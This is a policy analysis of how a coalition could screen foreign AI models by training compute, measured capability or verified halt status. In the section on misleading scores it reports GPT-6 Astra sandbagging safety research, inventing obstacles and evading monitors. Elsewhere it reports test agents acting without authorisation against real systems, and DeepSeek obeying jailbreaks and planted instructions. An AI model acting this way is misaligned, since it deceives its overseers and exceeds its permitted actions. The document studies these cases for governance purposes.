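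An import line at 10²⁶ would have admitted GPT-5, if the estimate is right, and one at 10²⁵ would have admitted the best Chinese open-weight models of early 2026. A line at 10²⁴ would have barred nearly every general-purpose model a business would want to import.

The argument for 10²⁴ is still good if the coalition adopts MIRI's limits at home. A member's own companies could lawfully have made any foreign product below that line, so no developer gains an advantage by training abroad. But MIRI's draft lets members keep using existing AI. To match it, the import rule would have to bar only models trained above the line after the halt began. Otherwise a member would have to give up a foreign model from 2025 but could keep a domestic one trained with as much compute.

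### Finding the number from abroad

Some developers publish their training compute. The American start-up Inflection AI reported 10²⁵ FLOP when it announced its Inflection-2 model. If a developer instead publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can apply the formula. With an open-weight model, officials can work out the number of active parameters from the downloaded files, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens the model was trained on.

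DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, is so close to the EU's line that it is hard to tell which side it is on. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion tokens, or 9.7 × 10²⁴. NVIDIA lists only "More than 10 Trillion Tokens", which means at least 2.9 × 10²⁴. All three figures are below the line, but they cover only pre-training, the first long pass over general data. If later stages added more than about 3% to the highest figure, the model would be over the line.

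Outsiders can also misjudge a model's size. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the weights were not yet public, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that it had 50 billion active parameters. The company's technical report put the number at 104.2 billion, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If K3 was trained on 32 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek's model, the early estimate would put its training compute at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, while the company's figure would put it at 2.0 × 10²⁵, twice the threshold.

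Without published details, officials can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the time the run took, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI puts this share at 30–50% for large runs. At that rate, 10,000 H100 chips would take roughly eight to thirteen months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Satellite images and building permits can reveal how many chips a data centre could hold. They don't show how the owner divided those chips between training one model, running experiments and serving customers, so they mostly give an upper limit on the model's training compute.

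Cost is a rougher guide to training compute. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but Epoch AI could use this only to narrow its compute to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hosted model's output speed is an even rougher guide. A model with fewer active parameters usually writes faster, but so does one running on better chips, and speed can't be used to estimate the amount of training data.

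As a last resort, officials can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models where both are known. A ban that relied on this method would in effect test capability. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some errors put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because the extra computation during use raises their scores.

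Epoch AI labels each estimate of training compute by its likely error. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is "Confident", which means within a factor of three in either direction. Kimi K2.5's is "Likely", within a factor of ten, and GPT-5's is "Speculative", within a factor of about thirty, so GPT-5 could be below the EU's threshold or far above California's.

Even a threefold error can decide a case. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's true figure lies anywhere from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵, a 10²⁵ threshold doesn't settle whether to admit it. The outcome depends on who has to prove what:

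- If officials must show that a model is over the line, they can safely bar only models with an estimate above about 3 × 10²⁵.
- If the developer must show that a model is under it, officials can bar everything estimated above about 3.3 × 10²⁴ until they see records.

The burden of proof therefore moves the effective line by a factor of nine. DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall just inside the group that has to produce records.

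It seems better to put the burden on the developer, which has the records and wants the sale. A developer well under the line loses little by sharing its logs, although some will refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

### The EU AI Act as a working rule

The EU already applies a compute threshold to foreign companies. The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

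The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of business users.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documentation ready for inspection. This documentation includes the training compute, so the Commission can demand a figure that outsiders would have to estimate. Makers of free, open-weight models need no representative unless their models pose a systemic risk.

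The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can still be sold in the EU if its provider evaluates it, reduces its risks, reports serious incidents and protects it against theft. A coalition could keep the EU AI Act's reach, notification duty and requirement for local representatives, but bar these models from its market instead of setting conditions for their sale. This approach works best on companies with European revenue to lose. A laboratory that publishes its weights and sells nothing in the coalition can ignore the notification duty, and officials would again have to estimate its models' training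 compute.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes ln 10 ÷ ln r years. With r = 3, that is about 2.1 years. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would then need less than 10²⁴ by early 2029, so an equally capable model could fall below MIRI's line.

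The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, and MIRI's draft relies on it. Newer estimates vary widely:

- *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold, from the falling prices of open models after subtracting cheaper hardware.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability and finds a sixfold fall a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, has a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.
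- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline number by weighting trends at different levels of ability. The median trend is 16-fold, and the author expects about 20-fold over the following year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Who estimates it | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 2.1 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months |
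| 10× | Epoch AI | 12 months |
| 20× | MIRI, expected rate | 9 months |
| 60× | MIRI, headline rate | 7 months |

The studies disagree partly because the data are poor. Researchers often don't know a model's training compute, and benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend. The high rates may also exaggerate what a small developer could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an older design. Two improvements of this kind may account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Epoch AI's review calculates that the compute needed would therefore fall about 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, so the tenfold fall would take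 nearly three years. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

A drafter should probably plan for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall tenfold within one to two years, though it could happen sooner. Something like this has already happened once. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Within months, DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1's performance with about a tenth of the compute, which put the two models on opposite sides of the EU's line.

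Evidence from hardware also gets weaker, because the same training run needs fewer chips over time and smaller groups of chips are easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if the compute needed falls threefold each year, a run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

The number of models above a fixed compute line keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models above the EU's line of 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The line therefore covers far more models than it did in 2023, and the models just below it are much more capable than those just below it then.

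Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. MIRI's draft addresses this by restricting research into better methods and lowering the thresholds when necessary. A coalition can stop such research in its member countries but not in a non-member's laboratories, so its import threshold would become outdated faster than the limits on its own developers would if every country had joined.

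### What the count leaves out

**Distillation** lets a developer benefit from training that another developer did. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Inkling's training compute total doesn't include the compute Moonshot AI used to train K2.5.

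The EU's rule of counting the computation used to generate artificial data barely helps, because generating text takes only about two operations per active parameter per token. A model the size of Kimi K2 would need 6.4 × 10²¹ operations to write 100 billion tokens, which is under 1% of MIRI's upper limit. That token count is Epoch AI's rough figure for what the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained from Anthropic's Claude. The coalition could instead add the whole training compute of the model that wrote the data. This would formally close the gap, but a great many small models would then count as large ones, and officials would have to prove where the data came from.

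Distillation has limits, though. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while smaller models trained on its output scored 62.1% (32 billion parameters) and 33.8% (1.5 billion). An Epoch AI writer guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but doubts it can cut it tenfold. On that estimate, distillation alone would not bring a typical 10²⁵ model under a 10²⁴ line.

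**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and strengthening whatever scored well. Producing these attempts takes many operations, and a formula based on pre-training tokens misses all of them. A legal definition can include them, as the EU's and California's do, but outsiders can rarely check the figure because developers publish so little about this stage. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models gained as much from this stage on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from roughly ten times the compute. It also reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

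**Computation at the time of use** comes after any import check. A customer can let a reasoning model work longer on a hard problem, or run many copies and keep the best answer, without changing the weights or the training compute count. No definition of training compute can cover this extra computation, which takes place on computers inside the coalition or on a foreign provider's servers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that growth in such computation could undermine their proposed agreement if governments wait too long to adopt it.

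### The case for compute and its critics

The basic reason for using training compute, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that larger training runs have produced more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can also plan and report compute before training begins, whereas officials can measure a model's abilities only once it exists. Large runs need thousands of expensive chips, so a false report would have to be consistent with the developer's purchases, electricity use and building size.

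The measure would also exempt nearly all ordinary software. Epoch AI looked for models above 10²⁵ in audio, biology and game-playing and found none. It also identified no image generators at that scale. The 33 models it lists above 10²⁵ make up less than 1% of its database. A ban at that level would not affect spam filters, medical scanners or translation apps unless their makers had built them on one of the large models. A line at 10²⁴ would affect more products, such as Meta's video generator Movie Gen, but still very few.

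Critics reply that compute is a poor measure of danger. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Epoch AI's figures support this. On its Capabilities Index, a single score drawn from many benchmarks, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, yet a 10²⁵ line would bar GPT-4 and admit K2.5. K2.5 also scores about the same as Grok 4, with roughly 1% of the training compute. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and both compute figures could be far off, but these factors are unlikely to account for a hundredfold difference.

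Defenders of compute thresholds usually answer that a threshold should only pick out models for closer inspection. That works for the EU, where a model over the line is then evaluated and its provider can argue for an exception. The argument is much weaker for an import ban that excludes every model over the line, because no inspection follows. Such a ban keeps out a large but outdated model and admits a newer, more dangerous one trained with less compute. Aramco Metabrain, built by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, is on Epoch AI's list at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, barely above the threshold. A ban would exclude it regardless of its capabilities, based on an estimate that could easily be wrong.

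Lowering the line over time would keep out newer, more efficient models, but it would gradually extend the ban to small software. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the coalition has to cut its threshold to a third each year to stay equally strict. After five years, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would fall to about 4 × 10²¹. That is less than the compute used to train ImageGPT, a 2020 research model that completes pictures, and 16 H100 chips could perform that many operations in about a week.

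## Setting the line by measured capability

A capability threshold bars a model because of what it can do, so it keeps working when developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, relays a disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. An import ban that used California's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would have let those models in.

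The drawback of a capability threshold is that someone has to test the model, which takes skilled staff, access to the model and a decision about what to look for.

### What the clause has to contain

A coalition that fears cyberattacks could ban foreign models that can, for example, break into widely used software without expert help. Its clause would specify a test, perhaps 100 programs with flaws known only to the tester, and a score, perhaps working attacks on ten of them. A model that reached the score would be banned, so sellers would want their models to do badly on the test.

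The clause should also fix the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time. An attacker can usually try again, so a test that allows one attempt understates the danger.

Either the developer or an outside tester could run the test. The developer knows the model best but benefits from a low score because it wants to sell the model. An outside tester has less to gain from a low score but depends on the developer for access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A coalition would need to see such evidence,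 so the clause should let the tester pass it to officials in confidence.

The tester also needs secure premises. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

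Finally, the clause needs a rule for a developer that refuses access. The simplest rule is to treat the model as if it had reached the score. Otherwise, any developer with a dangerous model would refuse. This rule is hard on small foreign firms that make harmless software and can't afford a test. The coalition can spare them by testing only models above some amount of training compute, or by paying for the tests itself.

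### Dangerous abilities and general ability

Some thresholds concern a particular danger, and developers already write these into their own safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this ability, an evaluator can ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates. This test is closer to the real danger than a biology exam, but it takes volunteers, supervision and time, so a coalition could hardly repeat it for every update of every foreign model.

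The ability to automate AI research is harder to test. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it with two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress in overall capabilities must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing that research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

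The threshold is fairly precise and still left room for that disagreement. It also measures how fast a company is working, which officials can't learn by examining a model. A coalition could instead give the model research tasks, but the results might mislead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. It also mentions METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The two findings may differ partly because Anthropic has stronger internal models than the public ones METR tested. But a model can probably speed up research without good research judgment if people supply the judgment and the model does the coding.

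Other thresholds are based on general ability, whatever its uses. They suit a coalition that fears superintelligence because they don't require anyone to predict the danger. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admits that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the company, and argues that AI can become very dangerous once it surpasses people at enough things, even if not at everything. But a general threshold low enough to catch unexpected dangers would also keep out good AI tutors, programmers and research assistants.

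### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then lets the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

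P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take an expert a quarter of h. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have an 80% horizon of a little under seven hours. The horizon measures the expert's working time, not the model's, which is usually much shorter.

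In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours, measured on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. If the coalition barred models with a horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week, the best public models would reach the line in about two months at that pace.

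A threshold in hours is easy to explain to a legislature, but it looks more exact than it is. One of the measure's main creators described its limits in a January 2026 note (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so the estimate couldn't have shown whether the model was above or below a five-hour threshold. Earlier estimates were typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, or 3.6 months of progress at the current rate.

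The type of task matters even more. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, so the clause would have to name the tasks as well as the hours. It should probably also use the 50% horizon rather than the 80% horizon. METR fits a single curve to all the results, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

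### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of general ability that does not require a set of tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of that number, 256, taken to the power of one over the number of tokens:

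256^(1/4) = 4

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. They measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's released model GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an internal model from November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If the newer rate continues from the internal model, OpenAI will reach 0.70 around February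 2027. At the older rate, it would have taken until 2028.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross one until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea. They proposed that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability should loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty.

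Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it for a limit. The most obvious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column applies a hypothetical limit that bars any model with a loss below 0.89.

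| Model | Loss | Capability score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Admitted |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Admitted |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Admitted |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Barred |

The limit would bar GPT-4.5 but admit two models that are more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, makes the same point about the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed although the models improved enormously.

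Kaplan's next objection is that a developer can deliberately worsen its model's loss with almost no downside. It could change how training ends, or add a second training goal, without weakening the finished product, and customers wouldn't complain because they don't pay for low loss. To get a worse score on a test of the finished model, a developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors could more easily catch. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that do occur. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about whether a subtler change was cheating.

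The third objection concerns safety. A limit on pre-training would push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through reinforcement learning together. Scores improved steadily with base model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan concedes that this evidence is preliminary. The largest model showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may explain its better score. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the argument, because its pre-training loss has been falling quickly.

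Perplexity per token also can't be compared directly between models that split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2, it has predicted the word equally well, but its perplexity is 2. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI also measured its loss on its own private code, which other developers don't have, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared dataset. They support the proposal as a first step, but warn that today's base models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers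 through post-training alone.

A more basic problem is that perplexity is a poor test for foreign products, because it describes the base model, while officials receive the finished one, and post-training changes the probabilities. A developer that publishes open weights may leave out the base model, and a hosted service may not reveal probabilities. An import ban also loses the advantage that Pachocki sees in an early warning, because training is over by the time a product reaches the border. Perplexity could work as a limit on the coalition's own developers, whose laboratories inspectors can enter.

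### Benchmarks and when they expire

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way to score the answers. Anyone with access to the finished model can run one, which suits an import ban much better. But benchmarks go out of date. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics test, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

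Saturation matters less for a ban than for a ranking, because a threshold at 50% would still separate strong models from weak ones today. The test fails when the coalition wants to admit current models and bar only better ones, because a score of 97.6% leaves almost no room above it. Developers can also inflate their scores on an old test more easily, whether deliberately or by accident, because its questions and similar ones tend to end up in training data. The coalition would need a stock of unpublished questions and someone to write harder ones every few months. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete as well. METR added its longer tasks in November.

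A composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index stays useful longer than a single test, because evaluators can add new tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones. *Over eight months of progress in two* recommends it for studying trends for this reason. A single model's score is still quite uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, its best released model, a difference about as large as the width of that interval.

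An index score also has no natural meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of a temperature scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. A rise from 150 to 155 might therefore bring a small increase in danger or a very large one. This is a strong objection to forecasts that extend a line on a chart, but it matters less for a threshold, which only needs the index to rank models correctly. The drafter still has to justify choosing one number over another. A sensible way is to find the models on the index that can already do something dangerous and set the line below the lowest-scoring one.

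### How governments test foreign models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models and publishes the results. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. The testers downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on their own servers, so the company had no part in the test.

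The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The centre also found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

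Given those results, a threshold on cyber ability would bar the American model first, because it was better at the tasks, while a threshold on obeying malicious requests would bar DeepSeek's. The coalition should mostly prefer thresholds on ability, at least for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. A coalition that admitted Chinese models because of the 2025 results would have had to reverse that decision within a year, once Zhipu's newest model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

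The American evaluations are also reports, with no threshold or automatic consequence. They show that a government can test a foreign model without its developer's help if the weights are public.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

With a hosted service, the provider can see the tester's questions and change the model afterwards.

| What the tester wants to do | Downloaded weights | Hosted service |
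|---|---|---|
| Test without the developer's consent | Yes | Only until the provider blocks the account |
| Keep the questions secret | Yes | No, the provider receives them |
| Remove the safeguards and test again | Yes, by further training | Only if the provider supplies such a version |
| Train the model on the task to see what it can do | Yes | Only if the provider offers this |
| Repeat the test on an identical model | Yes | Only if the provider keeps the old version |
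| Know that customers use the tested model | No, anyone may have altered their copy | Only with access to the provider's systems |
| Withdraw the model after a bad result | No, copies remain | Yes |

So officials can learn more about an open-weight model than about a hosted service, but they can do less about it. A hosted service can therefore start selling under a provisional licence and lose it later, while an open-weight model needs to be tested before release. A foreign developer has no duty to wait for that test, and the coalition may not learn of the model until it is published.

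机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outside auditors with access similar to an employee's, who could test models before release. Kaplan wants these evaluators to examine the unreleased models most likely to speed up AI research. A coalition could make such access a condition of selling a hosted service, and developers with large sales in member countries might accept it.

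### Ways a score can mislead

A model's measured capability depends on the tools and settings used in the test. In Anthropic's comparison of capability scores, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The settings could account for some or all of the three-point difference. A foreign developer could exploit this by submitting a model with weak tools, knowing that customers can attach better ones later. The coalition can reduce the problem by testing each model with the best tools available and ample computing power, and by setting the threshold some way below the level of capability it fears.

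**Deliberate underperformance** is harder to correct because the tester may not notice it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but could not find the exact cause, and its monitors missed most of the behaviour.

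Nobody had asked the model to do this, and a dangerous-capability test might raise similar doubts. The same model would have exceeded a 12% threshold in one setting but not the other. Models also increasingly recognise tests. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects this awareness to keep growing as perplexity falls.

To counter this, the tester can present the same task in several ways and count the highest score, and it can disguise the test as ordinary work. If it has downloaded the weights, it can also train the model briefly on similar tasks, which often brings out an ability that the model did not show at first. Larsen and colleagues recommend this training for abilities that a company has hidden on purpose. A high score is good evidence of danger, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety, because none of these methods proves that an ability is absent. A drafter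 can reflect this difference by making bans lasting and admissions temporary.

**Later improvements** can take a model past the line after officials have admitted it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. If better post-training can add ten points to base models of the same quality, outsiders with open weights may be able to add some of those points too. Users also discover abilities that testers didn't think to look for. The coalition should therefore treat each substantial update as a new model and repeat the tests at fixed intervals with the latest tools. It can act on new results for hosted services, but for open-weight models it has to guess in advance how much others will be able to improve them and leave a wider margin.

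Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is a reason to test the model without them. A hosted service deserves some credit for its safeguards because customers can't retrain the model, but poor safeguards offer little protection even there. DeepSeek's failed 94% of the time against a well-known trick.

Most of these corrections lower the threshold and increase the burden on the seller. Each one also extends the ban to more harmless models.

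### Few precedents in national law

Few AI laws ban a model for what it can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the August 2026 survey, found that prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on a use applies only after someone has misused the system, which is too late if the misuse could be catastrophic. The European Commission can designate a model partly on benchmark results, which is a closer precedent, but a designated model stays on sale.

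The survey also found that almost every evaluation body in its sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required model developers to undergo evaluation. Many likely members of a middle-power coalition therefore have people who could test a foreign model, but no law that would let them demand access to it or keep it off the market. The survey argues that states can close such gaps before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. A future member could start by giving its existing testers the power to demand access and suspend sales, and add capability thresholds later.

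## Exempting developers under verified halt obligations

An origin test bars AI from laboratories in non-member countries whether or not they stop dangerous training. A compute or capability threshold admits a laboratory's smaller models even if it keeps building larger ones. A coalition that wants developers to halt can instead bar all foreign AI except from developers with verified halt status. The central clause could read: "No member shall admit an AI product unless the developer of every model in it, and of every model from which those models derive, holds verified halt status." Without the words about derived models, a laboratory that had not halted could sell through a partner that had.

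This clause puts the burden of proof on the developer. It treats a developer who has never applied for status the same as one who has broken the limits. That is reasonable for a company with 50,000 AI chips, but it would shut out the crop-disease app. The coalition could grant status to developers who sign a declaration that they have never trained a model above MIRI's lower limit of 10²² FLOP, and check a few of them at random.

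Because status depends only on conduct, the clause also needs a cut-off date or a separate test for models finished before the halt.

### What inspectors have to establish

A developer that has halted trains no models above the limits, does no banned research and can account for its chips. MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed rules for checking this. Scher and colleagues wrote them for member states, but a coalition could offer the same terms to outsiders who volunteer.

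| Duty | What inspectors check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Account for chips | A register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Within 120 days, then every 90 days |
| No training above the limits | Code, data and planned operations; activity of the chips | Before each run above the lower limit; continuously on site |
| No banned research | Interviews, job changes, auditors inside risky organisations | No fixed interval |
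| No hidden sites | Short-notice "challenge" inspections | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 a year per country |

The chip register matters most, because a developer with a hidden cluster can pass every other check. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

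Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. A coalition without the United States and China would need its own inspectors, and most middle powers have few people who could read a frontier laboratory's training code.

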